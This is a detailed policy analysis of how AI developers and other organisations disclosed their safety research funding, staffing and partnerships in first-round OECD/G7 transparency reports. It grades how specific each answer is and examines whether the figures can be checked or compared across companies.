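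- About $1 million for research on fairness, through the Amazon Research Awards.

The second and third of these come closest to the narrow meaning of AI safety research. It is unclear from the wording whether the £5 million was in cash or in computing credits, like the $5 million just before it. Amazon described both as commitments and did not say over what period it would provide them.

Amazon's answers to 6a and 6c do not say how much of the $20 million it contributed or which three years the programme covered. In 6a, Amazon wrote that it and the NSF had "jointly funded" the programme, but in 6c it wrote that the collaboration "represents a $20 million investment", so a reader who saw only 6c could easily attribute the whole sum to Amazon. If the two had split the cost equally, Amazon's share would have been $10 million.

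Amazon also described its partnerships with 14 universities and research institutions, which it calls hubs. These partnerships had funded over 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021. In its answer, Amazon did not say how many of these concerned safety or what they cost. It also gave no amount for its annual grants for cybersecurity research, some of which is on generative AI.

For 6b, Amazon mentioned only its work with C2PA and similar organisations, and gave no figures. Google and Microsoft also mentioned C2PA in their 6b answers, and it appears in the 5b answer that OpenAI referred to. None of the four companies said how much its membership or the related research cost.

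Amazon's reply to 6c repeats the $20 million, the 120 projects and the 65 fellowships. It adds several programmes without giving their budgets, including research centres at two universities and a competition for work on trusted AI. It also cites the safety work on Nova Premier, one of its most capable models, as an example of its "structured approach to safety research". In Amazon's PDF version, the link for further details leads to an evaluation of the model's critical risks, so Amazon was counting tests of its own product as research. Some of that testing may have required new methods, but a company would need to do much of it anyway to decide whether a model was safe to release.

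In reply to question 6d, Amazon gave figures for the efficiency of its data centres but not for how much it had invested to achieve it. A new liquid-cooling system reduces the energy used for cooling by up to 46% at peak times. Amazon's data centres had an average power usage effectiveness, which is total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment, of 1.15, against an industry average of 1.25. This means that for every 100 units of energy its computers used, Amazon used another 15, mainly for cooling and other support.

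Like Google and Microsoft, Amazon wrote mostly about the environment in this answer. Its social examples were projects that use AI to help people, such as a crisis hotline for victims of abuse, rather than research on harm AI might cause. It did not discuss job losses.

Amazon gave the most detail of the five companies on money for outside safety research, but disclosed nothing comparable about its own staff. Under 4a it described a central Responsible AI Governance team that works with other teams across the company, but gave no headcount. Under 1f it mentioned safety research at its AGI lab in San Francisco, but gave no budget or number of researchers.

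### The figures in one table

The table covers money, staff, computing power, and grants or other support for outsiders. It includes figures from other parts of the reports that readers might take for safety resources, but leaves out results such as the number of papers published.

| Company | Question | Figure disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1c | More than 100 external red teamers for GPT-4o |
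| OpenAI | 5b, to which 6b and 6c refer | $2 million fund for AI education, shared with Microsoft |
| Anthropic | None | None |
| Google | 1f | $10 million in initial funding for the AI Safety Fund, shared with partners |
| Google | 1f | External testers of Gemini 1.5 working full-time or one to two days a week; number not given |
| Google | 7b | $120 million for AI education and training |
| Google | 7d | $25 million call for projects using AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals |
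| Microsoft | 2g | More than 10,000 people in its threat intelligence community |
| Microsoft | 4b | Over 540 employees in its Responsible AI Community, more than half of them full-time |
| Microsoft | 5b | $2 million fund for AI education, shared with OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 6a | $20 million in computing credits for AI research in general; 38 grants so far |
| Microsoft | 6a and 6c | 24 fellows in 13 research collaborations |
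| Microsoft | 6d | $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya, with G42 |
| Microsoft | 7a | $4.7 billion in grants, discounted software and services for digital access, skills and related work |
| Amazon | 6a and 6c | $20 million programme on fairness in AI, shared with the NSF |
| Amazon | 6a | $5 million in computing credits for the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Amazon | 6a | £5 million for the Alignment Project |
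| Amazon | 6a | About $1 million for fairness research through the Amazon Research Awards |
| Amazon | 6a and 6c | Over 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021, on all subjects |

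## What did the other organisations say, and how did the OECD sum up the answers?

At least eight of the other 20 first-round participants answered the four questions in Section 6 without giving any figure for money or computing power. They were NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, Salesforce, KYP.ai, Data Privacy and AI, and Fayston Preparatory School. Only Fayston made clear how many people were doing the work it described (one). The more concrete answers named a project, a partner or a published tool, and several of these came from Japanese companies.

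### Japanese technology and telecoms groups

Fujitsu (2025) wrote in reply to 6a that it had "invested greatly" in technologies that promote fairness and security and remove bias and misinformation. It gave no amount, so "greatly" is as vague as OpenAI's "heavily". Fujitsu listed results instead: academic articles, white papers, entries in an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a fairness tool that it released as open source with the Linux Foundation.

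In its answer to 6b, Fujitsu said that Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that funds research, chose it in 2024 to develop technology for analysing disinformation. Under 5b, Fujitsu described a government project with industry and universities to build a platform that would detect fake text, images, audio and video and check them against surrounding evidence. This is close to what 6b asks about, but Fujitsu did not say how much NEDO was paying or whether Fujitsu was adding money of its own.

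Fujitsu's partners in 6c include the University of Oxford and the Technical University of Munich, for research on AI ethics, and Ochanomizu University in Japan, for a new laboratory that works on gender equality. Fujitsu also counted an arrangement to supply five of its software tools to an Italian start-up that sells AI governance services, which looks more like business than research. The few headcounts it gave under 1g are for committee seats, such as three people on a European standards committee, and it did not say how many researchers it employs on safety.

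Fujitsu did not answer question 6d, which is about reducing the risks that AI itself creates. It instead described "social digital twins", computer models of cities and societies that can help to plan transport, track epidemics or prepare for climate change.

KDDI (2025) carries out its safety research through a subsidiary, KDDI Research. Its reply to 6a is a single sentence naming five topics, with a link to a document in Japanese, but the other answers are more precise:

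- For 6b, KDDI described research on detecting machine-translated text, with a link to a published paper, and on watermarking images to identify their source. It wrote under 5b that it had not yet put this work into operation.
- For 6c, it named national projects to organise research on AI security, which had led to a public website, the AI Security Portal.
- For 6d, it described cooling data-centre servers by immersing them in liquid, and research on how the misuse and degradation of AI could harm society.

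KDDI's answer to 6d covers environmental and social risks in three sentences. Under 7a, KDDI mentioned its financial investments in AI start-ups, including ELYZA, a model developer that is now its subsidiary, but did not connect them with safety.

In reply to 6a, NTT (2025) listed research on reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), on controlling inappropriate output, and on a cybersecurity system that adapts as attackers change their methods. It was also developing ways to protect AI systems against threats, including those that come through suppliers. In reply to 6c, which asks about joint projects, NTT repeated some of these topics and named no partner.

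NTT reported no research under 6b. It explained that its language-model services produce only text, that labelling the text might affect the user experience, and that it covers labelling in its user agreements. In effect, NTT treats the question as irrelevant until it offers image generation. KDDI's work on machine-translated text suggests that companies whose services produce only text also have relevant research to do.

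NTT answered question 6d by describing its research on Japanese language models far smaller than GPT-4. The smaller models would cost less to train and run, and would have less environmental impact. NTT gave almost the same text in answer to question 7a, on the benefits of AI. The research may well reduce energy use, but the lower costs would be enough reason for a company to pursue it.

NEC (2025) organised its answer to 6c under six headings that closely follow Action 8 of the Code. They include democratic values and the protection of children and vulnerable groups, both of which the questionnaire leaves out. The headings therefore cover Action 8 better than the question required, but they contain only four different pieces of work, because a dataset for assessing ethical and bias risks appears under three of them. NEC repeated the whole list in its answers to 6d and 7a, so the three answers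 contain 18 entries, nine of which are the same dataset. NEC did not say how large the dataset was, what it had cost or how many people had worked on it.

SoftBank (2025) read 6a very broadly. Some of the topics in its answer are plainly safety research, such as Japanese-language benchmarks for testing safety, bias in the text used to train models, and bias that arises when one model grades another. But it also covers a "Red Team" of hackers who attack SoftBank's internal systems to find weaknesses, the construction of data centres in dispersed locations, and the spread of 5G and 6G mobile networks. SoftBank reasoned that dispersed data centres would make AI services more reliable in a disaster, and robustness is on the list in 6a. If SoftBank had given one investment figure for everything in its answer, most of it would almost certainly have been for data centres and mobile networks.

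### Business software companies

Salesforce (2025), which sells customer-management software, named several teams under 6a but did not give their sizes. Its AI researchers had published work on measuring trust and safety in language models and released AuditNLG, a free library of safety tools. A separate Trust & Safety team reviewed products for risks. Its Office of Ethical and Humane Use had "funded ongoing user research", which was the closest Salesforce came in Section 6 to describing a safety budget. The research topics included what customers want from watermarking and bias detection, what worries people about autonomous agents, and how Generation Z sees AI. Much of this could equally be market research, since a company selling AI products needs to know what its customers want.

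Salesforce answered 6b and 6c mostly by listing memberships, including one in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Amazon supported the consortium with computing credits, but Salesforce did not say whether it contributed money or staff time. For 6d, it described product settings, such as a marketing tool's default of leaving demographic characteristics unselected, and referred readers to Section 7 for environmental risks.

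Salesforce's most relevant environmental work appears under 7d, where it described the AI Energy Score, a tool for comparing how much energy different models use. It released the tool with Carnegie Mellon University and the AI companies Hugging Face and Cohere, and again gave no cost. Under 7b, it reported giving $23 million to education in 2023, including $6 million to non-profits that teach AI skills. As in Google's report, the figures appear in answers about teaching people to use AI.

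KYP.ai is a German company whose software runs on employees' computers and analyses how they work. Bogen and colleagues class it as medium-sized. In reply to 6a, it described no research of its own (KYP.ai, 2025). It wrote that it follows industry trends, attends meetings held by the OECD and European data protection authorities, monitors what customers need, and acts on official recommendations. In reply to 6c, it wrote that it was looking for pilot projects to join and was planning its own initiatives for 2025 and 2026.

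For 6d, KYP.ai reported research on "costs optimization" for private companies, at "micro scale". Few of these answers give any indication of scale, and this one seems to mean small projects for individual customers. The subject is a poor fit, because helping companies cut costs does not obviously reduce the socio-economic risks of AI, and could add to them if the savings come from employing fewer people.

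### A consultancy and a school

The smallest participants were more open about their limits but gave no more figures. Data Privacy and AI (2025), a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, described its part in safety research under 6c as "curently in children's shoes, should be more". "In children's shoes" is a literal translation of a German idiom meaning "in its infancy". None of the large developers said in Section 6 that it should be doing more.

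The consultancy's other answers were mostly about methods. For 6a it listed training, testing tools, risk-management software and self-assessment, all of which apply existing knowledge. It gave identical replies to 6d and 7a, naming a design standard, training in the principles of trustworthy AI, and a management approach based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals.

Data Privacy and AI was also the only one of the eight to mark a question in Section 6 "not applicable". The consultancy gave this answer to 6b, on content authentication, without giving a reason. It gave the same answer to 2c, on testing, and explained that it was not a developer. TELUS Digital gave a similar reason for marking multiple sections not applicable. Not developing AI is a good reason for having no model tests to report, but a weaker one for skipping a question about research, because organisations that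 do not develop AI can still fund or join research. KYP.ai's report contains "N/A" six times, but only in optional boxes for further comments, so a text search for unanswered questions would be misleading.

Fayston Preparatory School (2025), in South Korea, submitted a report written in the first person. Its author had designed a set of rules and checklists for using AI in schools, which no school had yet adopted. Under 6a, the author described tools such as checklists for explaining AI decisions and forms for assessing bias. Under 6b, the author called the project "currently self-funded and independently authored" and said they were looking for institutions willing to try it out.

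That short phrase shows who paid for the work and how many people wrote it. Microsoft does not give this information for any of its research projects in its 60 pages. But the work is one person's proposal and has not been piloted. Bogen and colleagues class Fayston as medium-sized, like KYP.ai, because their table goes by the size of the organisation, not the number of people working on AI. A count of participants by size would therefore give a misleading picture of the resources behind the reports.

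### The OECD's analysis of 20 reports

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's working paper on the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published on 25 September 2025. They examined the submissions of 20 organisations by subject, broadly in the order of the questionnaire, and presented the results as "preliminary insights". Some findings also draw on participants' views of the exercise, for example that it had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

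The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* condenses the paper into ten findings, which refer to "most organisations", "many organisations" and "a small number" without giving any counts. The OECD also did not score or rank the reports. Participants strongly opposed ranking because they thought it could penalise honest answers and discourage organisations from taking part.

The OECD's sixth finding, which concerns Section 6, begins "Investment in AI safety is growing". According to the OECD, organisations were putting resources into areas including cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation, often through their own research and development, open-source releases, and partnerships with governments, universities and civil society. The finding does not give the total or range of investment, or the number of organisations that disclosed an amount.

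The list of activities matches the answers well. Fujitsu and Salesforce had released open-source tools, KDDI was taking part in national projects, and NEC was working on bias. The list also reflects the whole group, in which telecoms operators and software companies outnumber the developers of the most capable models. The finding does not include interpretability research, which OpenAI described in some detail.

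The claim that investment is growing is much harder to support from the answers. Showing growth requires figures for at least two dates, and this was the first round of reporting. The questionnaire did not ask how spending had changed, and the answers to the 2024 pilot were confidential. Microsoft reported growth in its Responsible AI Community, but one company's increase does not show a trend across all 20 organisations. The OECD could not have measured growth in AI safety investment from these reports, although investment may well have been growing in 2025. A safer summary would have been "organisations describe a wide range of safety research".

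The OECD could not calculate a total for the same reason. Twelve of the 20 reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the eight organisations named at the start, and none of the twelve organisations said in Section 6 how much it spent on its own safety research. The OECD could still have reported how many organisations gave any amount, which would have shown readers how little the section had produced. Amazon's four sums for outside research came a month too late to be included.

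The OECD's publicity went further than the evidence in another way. An OECD press release (2025) opened by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It would have been more accurate to say that developers report taking these steps, because the claim was based on their own descriptions, which the OECD Secretariat had not verified.

The trade press paid more attention than the OECD to how uneven the answers were. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) wrote that the analysis revealed "wide variance", partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. The OECD acknowledged that comparability between reports was "sometimes limited", and passed on participants' suggestions for structured response options, a shared glossary and separate tracks for developers, deployers and research bodies. The suggestions it listed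 did not include a request for figures on safety spending or staff.

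## How specific are the answers, and can they be checked?

The OECD did not score the first-round reports, so there is no official measure of how detailed the answers on safety research are. The specificity scale below is this reference's own, and its examples come from an invented company.

| Grade | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No content of its own: blank, "not applicable" or only a cross-reference | "See our website." |
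| 1 | A general statement | "We work hard to make our models safe." |
| 2 | A named programme, team or publication | "Our Alignment Team published a paper on deception in chatbots." |
| 3 | A figure without a denominator | "We gave $9 million to university safety research." |
| 4 | A figure with a denominator and a period | "In 2025, 90 of our 600 research staff worked on safety." |

An answer gets the grade of its most specific item. Only the words in the answer count, so a link to a page of figures does not raise the grade. Figures count only if they describe safety resources, meaning money, staff, computing power or support for outside researchers. "Safety" has the same broad meaning as in question 6a, which includes fairness and security. Specific tools and datasets count as publications.

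### Grades for 6a and 6c

Question 6a asks how an organisation advances research and investment in safety and related subjects. Question 6c asks whether it takes part in safety research projects.

| Organisation | 6a | Reason | 6c | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | Four sums for outside research | 3 | $20 million fairness programme |
| Microsoft | 3 | 24 fellows in 13 research collaborations | 3 | Repeats the same figures |
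| Google | 2 | Names the AI Safety Fund, but not its size | 2 | Names its academic research awards |
| Fujitsu | 2 | Names a fairness tool released as open source | 2 | Names its university partners |
| Salesforce | 2 | Names teams and a library of safety tools | 2 | Names groups it belongs to |
| OpenAI | 2 | Links to its own papers | 0 | Only refers to 5b |
| KDDI | 1 | Lists five topics in one sentence | 2 | Names a public website on AI security |
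| NTT | 1 | Lists research topics | 1 | Repeats topics and names no partner |
| KYP.ai | 1 | Follows trends and attends meetings | 1 | Is looking for projects to join |
| Data Privacy and AI | 1 | Lists general methods | 1 | Describes its work as at an early stage |
| Anthropic | 0 | Only refers to five sections of its website | 0 | Only refers to one section |

Three more answers get a 2. SoftBank named its Red Team under 6a, and Fayston described particular checklists and forms. Under 6c, NEC described a dataset for assessing bias, which it listed under three headings, but the repetition does not raise the grade. Of these 25 answers, three get a 0, seven a 1, eleven a 2, four a 3 and none a 4.

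Microsoft and Amazon received all four 3s, based on their support for outside researchers rather than their own safety staff or spending. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safety research is of great interest to outsiders, received the three 0s.

Amazon's three-year fairness programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) came closest to a 4. To earn a 4, Amazon would have had to give the dates, its own share of the $20 million and a total to compare it with, such as all its research grants over the same period. Microsoft's count of over 540 people working on responsible AI would have earned only a 3 even if the company had put it in 6a. The 33% growth Microsoft reported is relative to the group's earlier size, not the company's total research staff.

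The grades measure how detailed an answer is, not how much safety work the company does. A company that reported spending 0.01% of its 2025 research budget on safety would get a 4, while a company with a thousand safety researchers would get a 1 if it wrote only that it takes safety seriously.

### Hard cases

If cross-references counted, OpenAI's answer to 6c would deserve a 2. The $2 million fund mentioned in 5b would not raise the score to a 3, because it pays for public education about AI and should not count as safety investment. The rest of 5b names an industry coalition and a government task force.

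Microsoft's $20 million in cloud credits is a milder case, because only an unspecified part went to safety research. The company's score of 3 for question 6a therefore depends on the 24 fellows, whose collaborations with Microsoft include work on measuring AI risks. The score is still a little generous, since the fellowship programme covers AI's effects on society as a whole.

Google's "more than 300 papers" doesn't count towards a 3, because researchers can publish more papers without any increase in staff or spending, for example by splitting their results into shorter papers.

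KDDI's answer to 6a is on the border between 1 and 2. The sentence only lists topics, but KDDI linked it to a document in Japanese, and a reader who counted that document as a named publication would give the answer a 2. Two people using the scale would probably disagree about a few answers like this, so a one-grade difference between companies means little.

The most debatable grade is Anthropic's 0 for both answers. It reflects only the text Anthropic submitted to the OECD, and someone who followed the links in April 2025 would probably have found relevant information. In an archived copy of the linked page, Anthropic described free credits for researchers, testing by named outside bodies, and an initiative to fund evaluations developed by other organisations. If Anthropic had pasted that text into its answers, both would have earned a 2, but not a 3, because the archived copy gives no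 amount of money for safety research.

### What a reader could check

The OECD leaves any checking to readers, and what they can check depends on the kind of claim.

Published papers are the easiest evidence to check. In its 6a answer, OpenAI linked to several pieces of research, including a study of fairness in ChatGPT. Anyone can open these links to confirm that the research exists and see what it found and who did it. The author list gives a rough idea of how many people took part, but not how much of their time the project took, what the computing cost, or whether the team still exists. Companies choose which papers to mention, so a few good examples could come from a large programme or a very small one.

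Grant programmes create records outside the company because someone else receives the money. The NSF, a US government agency, publishes details of its awards, so a reader could look for the projects in the fairness programme that Amazon helped to fund. The UK's AI Security Institute could confirm or deny Amazon's £5 million commitment to the Alignment Project. Grant records can show who received a grant and how large it was, but they may not separate a company's money from its partner's. If the company leaves out the names, as OpenAI did for its grants and fellowships, a reader would not know which records to search.

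OpenAI's statement that it invests "heavily" in safety research cannot be checked. "Heavily" could describe $5 million a year or $500 million, so no document could prove the statement wrong. The same is true of Fujitsu's statement that it "invested greatly" and Google's that it "continuously" invests in responsible AI.

An answer can also be specific but impossible for outsiders to verify. For example, nobody outside Microsoft can count the members of its Responsible AI Community. But Microsoft has more reason to be accurate when it publishes a precise number than when it uses a word like "heavily", because an employee could dispute the number or the next year's figure could look inconsistent with it.

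### Links to a page that changes

All of Anthropic's Section 6 answers depend on a page called "Voluntary Commitments", which the company keeps revising, and Anthropic did not say which version it meant. A link to a finished paper would be safer, because the paper is likely to stay the same.

Three copies of that page show how much the answers have changed without any edit to the report. The table covers two sections that Anthropic cited in 6d. Anthropic also cited one of them, "Public Benefit Research and Support", in 6a.

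| Date on the copy | Public Benefit Research and Support | Economic Impact Research |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Customers' projects and free credits for researchers; no sums | A new index of AI's economic effects; no sums |
| 28 August 2025 | Adds a contribution to Carnegie Mellon University; no sums | Adds grants of $10,000 to $50,000 |
| 23 July 2026 | $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation; $150 million for a fellowship programme | Adds a $200 million research fund |

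If linked text counted, Anthropic's answer to 6d therefore scored a 2 using the oldest copy of the linked page and a 3 using either later copy. The company announced the $200 million research fund in June 2026, 14 months after it submitted the report. A reader who clicked the link that July could easily have mistaken the fund for part of the 2025 answer.

The risk of confusion is greater for 6a, which is about safety research. The $200 million Gates partnership supports global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. The $150 million goes to Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people early in their careers with non-profits for a year. In July 2026 both appeared in a section that Anthropic had cited in answer to a question about safety investment, although neither is a safety research programme.

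Other wording became less committal. In the oldest copy, in the part of the page it cited for 6c, Anthropic wrote that it had "launched an initiative to fund third-party evaluations" of advanced AI capabilities. By August 2025, it had changed this to "may fund". The change does not prove that Anthropic had cut the programme, because both later copies still mention the initiative under technical standards. But a reader of the live page could not know that the wording had been firmer.

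The version that applied in April 2025 has to be inferred. The oldest copy is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, so someone must have edited the text after its stated date. The headings suggest that this copy is close to the right version. In answer 2c, Anthropic cited a section called "Security During External Testing", which is the heading in the oldest copy. By August 2025 the heading was "Cybersecurity During External Testing". The report itself has a publication date of 15 April on the OECD's web version of Anthropic's answers and 22 April on the PDF.

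All the headings that Anthropic cited in Section 6 were still on the page in July 2026. That makes the answers easier to follow, but it also makes new text under those headings harder to notice than a missing heading would be.

Anthropic partly remedies this by listing archived copies for each half-year from January 2025 to June 2026 at the bottom of the live page. Readers can use them to see roughly what the page contained at the time, but not its exact wording on a particular day. The OECD's record links only to the live page.

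A company that has signed several sets of voluntary commitments can reasonably keep one page up to date. Anthropic wrote that these commitments overlap considerably, and a single page saves it from maintaining a separate account for each. The live page is also better for readers who want to know what the company does today, but it makes it harder to compare two years or hold the company to what it reported. An organisation's attestation that its report is accurate cannot sensibly cover text it wrote a year later.

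Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations answer inside the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and add a short explanation to any link. Anthropic would have had to paste in a few paragraphs per question. The text would have gone out of date, but it would have been a fixed record of Anthropic's answers as of April 2025.

### What the Brookings study found

In a January 2026 Brookings study, Bogen and nine colleagues looked at the same problems across the whole questionnaire. They read 24 first-round reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed, among others, people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major AI developers and deployers.

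The survey is the weakest of the three sources. Its respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent any wider group. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The questionnaire, in the annex by Bogen and colleagues, also has no question specifically about safety research or investment, so the survey cannot show how many people want figures on them. These limits matter less for the findings on detail, which readers can check against the text of the reports.

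Based on that text, the study found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", even those that were more detailed than other companies' answers. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates or benchmark scores. Bogen and colleagues did not say how many of the 24 reports contained such numbers, so "rarely" is their judgement. The grades for 6a and 6c are consistent with this finding, although the figures missing there concern what went into the work rather than how well it performed.

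The study also found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in force from plans and pilots. Anthropic's linked page, for example, lists nine ways of assessing risk, including threat modelling and testing before release, under the phrase "we may employ the following techniques". Anthropic made clear that it had already done some of these, such as achieving a certification. For others, a reader cannot tell whether the company uses the technique on every model, on some models or only when it sees a need. KDDI avoided this ambiguity by simply stating that it had not yet put its research on content authentication into operation.

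Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers of large general-purpose models sometimes gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had published themselves, even though they faced intense public scrutiny and had the staff to write detailed answers. The study does not name these companies, but its description of short, uniform answers with outside links closely fits Anthropic's report. The pattern is weaker in Section 6 as a whole. Microsoft and Amazon, which also face scrutiny and have large staffs, gave the most specific answers, while two of the smaller participants, KYP.ai and Data Privacy and AI, gave only general ones.

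Some of the authors and their institutions had ties to the companies they were studying. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. The study states that donations did not influence its findings. These ties could have led the authors to soften their criticism or avoid naming companies, but they are unlikely to explain the study's conclusion that the reports were vague.

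Bogen and colleagues also wanted organisations to disclose whether independent auditors had reviewed any part of a report and, if so, who they were, when they reviewed it and what they found. For safety resources, an audit could help more than extra links. An auditor with access to payroll and computing records could confirm a figure such as Microsoft's staff count without the company publishing those records.

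## Can the answers be compared across companies?

Comparison is one of the framework's stated aims. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the web page that introduced version 1, promised "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". The phrase does not mention budgets, but the Code treats safety research and investment as ways of mitigating risk, so the aim reasonably extends to Section 6. One test is to try to rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon by the resources they put into safety, using only their first-round reports.

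### An attempted ranking

The answers can't be used to rank the five companies by the resources they put into safety research. None disclosed how much money or computing power went into its own safety research, and only Microsoft gave a staff count.

Microsoft is the only one of the five companies that gave staff figures a reader could convert into spending. Its figures imply at least 270 full-time staff. 270 people would cost $54 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, or $135 million at $500,000 each. It would still make little sense to compare Microsoft's payroll with Amazon's grants to universities.

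That leaves support for outside researchers, for which three companies gave sums. The table lists any sum that went at least partly to safety research in the broad sense used in question 6a, which includes fairness. It converts pounds to dollars at $1.30 per pound.

| Company | Sums disclosed | Possible size of the company's own contribution to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5 million in computing credits; £5 million; about $1 million; $20 million shared with the NSF | $12.5 million to $32.5 million |
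| Microsoft | $20 million in computing credits for AI research in general | Up to $20 million |
| Google | $10 million in initial funding for the AI Safety Fund, shared with partners | Up to $10 million |
| OpenAI | Grants and fellowships, without amounts | Unknown |
| Anthropic | None | Unknown |

The ranges are wide because the companies did not separate their own money from their partners', or safety research from other research. The lower figure for Amazon is based on the NSF paying almost all of the $20 million, and the higher figure is based on Amazon paying almost all of it.

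Amazon's minimum is higher than Google's maximum, but Amazon may not have spent more, because at least $5 million of its support was in credits for its own cloud service. Amazon described its research awards as a mixture of money and credits, and did not say which form the £5 million took. If all of this was in credits, and they cost Amazon half of what customers would pay, its minimum falls to just over $6 million, which is within Google's range. Google's total could also be higher than the table suggests, because it funded academic awards but did not state their value.

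Microsoft could rank first, second or third among the three, and there is no basis for ranking OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison of the companies' own research therefore fails for lack of a common measure. For outside grants, the reader can choose a measure but can't work out how much each company paid for safety.

Better grant figures would not make the answers comparable either, because a company that did all its safety research itself would come last in a ranking by grants, however much it spent on that research.

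### Different boundaries

Even if every company had published a safety budget, the totals would depend on what each counted as safety, as these invented figures for two firms show.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $40 million | $40 million |
| Content moderation | $160 million | $160 million |
| Counts moderation as safety? | No | Yes |
| Reported investment in safety | $40 million | $200 million |

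The firms spend the same amounts on the same things, but Firm B appears to invest five times as much in safety. If Firm B then halved its alignment research to $20 million and raised moderation to $190 million, it could report that its safety investment had grown by 5%.

The real reports show the same problem with work on hostile hackers and propagandists. OpenAI reported its efforts to disrupt influence operations under 6a, on safety research. Google also used 6a to mention research into how government-backed attackers try to use AI. Under 2g, on information security, Microsoft reported the related work of tracking more than 300 groups of attackers in 2023. A reader who added up the Section 6 answers would count some of this work for OpenAI and Google but miss what Microsoft reported under 2g.

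### Different reporting units and standpoints

Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined company-wide policies with material on specific models, and one was mainly about specific models.

This matters most when a reader compares a large group with a company that mainly builds models. Google's total of more than 300 papers combines the output of Google Research and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's responsible AI staff review a wide range of products, including a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Anthropic has a much narrower business. Comparing absolute numbers would favour the large groups, while comparing safety staff as a share of all employees would favour Anthropic, since most people at Google and Microsoft do not work on AI models.

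Amazon's report focuses on the Nova models, but the grants it mentions for outside research came from the company as a whole. Dividing those grants by the cost of developing Nova would exaggerate how much priority Amazon gives to safety, while using all of Amazon's research spending would understate it, because that total includes work unrelated to AI.

Bogen and colleagues also found that organisations wrote from different standpoints. Eight reports were written mainly from the standpoint of a developer, which builds AI models, and six from that of a deployer, which uses them. The other ten took a mixed or different approach. Their table of reports lists each organisation's size and the length of its report in pages, but not the report's scope or standpoint, so readers who want to compare similar reports have to sort them themselves.

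Developers and deployers can do different safety work on the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with GPT-4o. OpenAI, which built the model, had outsiders look for weaknesses before launch. Microsoft then used the model's audio abilities in Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its AI assistant. Microsoft reported that internal and external teams tested both the model and the finished product. It also added a safeguard to stop the product from imitating people's voices. Because Microsoft could build on OpenAI's work, it might have spent less to reach the same level of safety.

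Shared work could also be counted twice. OpenAI wrote that a Deployment Safety Board it shares with Microsoft reviews launches in certain circumstances. Each company could reasonably include the board's work in its own total.

Bogen and colleagues found that smaller deployers and advisory firms may struggle with questions on research and investment because the relevant facts are spread across clients and partners. A short answer from one of these organisations may therefore be a poor indication of how much safety work goes into the systems it uses.

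### Different dates

Amazon reported more than six months after the other four companies, which could affect comparisons of staff numbers. Microsoft's Responsible AI Community, for example, had grown by 33% in about a year, to over 540 people. At the same rate, it would have had more than 620 by the end of October. If Amazon had given a headcount, part of any difference from Microsoft's could have reflected the later date.

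The OECD labels each report with a quarter, such as "Q2 2025" for Microsoft and "Q4 2025" for Amazon, but the labels do not show which period the figures cover. Amazon's count of research projects goes back to 2021, while Microsoft's count of cases referred for specialist review covers calendar year 2024.

### Free-form answers

Differences in length make the reports even harder to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer. Page counts can't replace the missing figures, because a longer report does not necessarily describe more safety research. TELUS Digital submitted the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked multiple sections "not applicable". KYP.ai described no safety research of its own in Section 6, yet its report had 27 pages, only one fewer than Google's.

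About a third of the organisations relied on references to their own earlier answers, according to Bogen and colleagues. Comparing reports one question at a time is therefore unreliable. Readers would miss some work, such as OpenAI's on content authentication, if they skipped the references, and could count the same project several times if they followed them all.

The OECD describes the framework as a "standardised structure", whereas Hersey, writing for the news service MLex, attributed the wide variance between reports partly to the unstructured form. Both descriptions are accurate, because the framework standardised the questions but not the answers. When two answers differ, a reader often cannot tell whether the companies do different things or describe the same things differently. The same uncertainty affects the OECD's finding that approaches to identifying risk are "as diverse as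 the areas of concern".

Better search tools would help a little. The OECD's website lets readers browse reports by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding filters for the type and size of organisation and for particular questions. A reader could then compare Anthropic's answer to 6a with OpenAI's without sorting through answers from a school and several telecoms companies. The reader still couldn't compare the two companies' budgets, because neither disclosed one.

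Bogen and colleagues pointed out that a company with unusually strong practices gains little reputation from reporting if outsiders cannot see how it differs from its peers. Companies with weak practices have an interest in keeping answers hard to compare, because a clearer comparison could expose them.

### What readers can compare

Readers can compare which topics companies chose to mention. Among the dangers they test for or track, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all listed chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, and models that can act autonomously or carry out AI research. Google's examples were self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself), cyberattacks, harm to children, and persuasion. Across the wider group, Hersey found that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

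Partnerships are easier to compare because the companies name their partners. All five companies mentioned the Frontier Model Forum, and all except Anthropic mentioned C2PA, the content-provenance coalition. OpenAI and Amazon each reported that METR had evaluated one of their models. But companies that name the same partner can be involved with it to different degrees. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft wrote that they had signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, while OpenAI only listed the Forum among the bodies whose standards work it contributes to.

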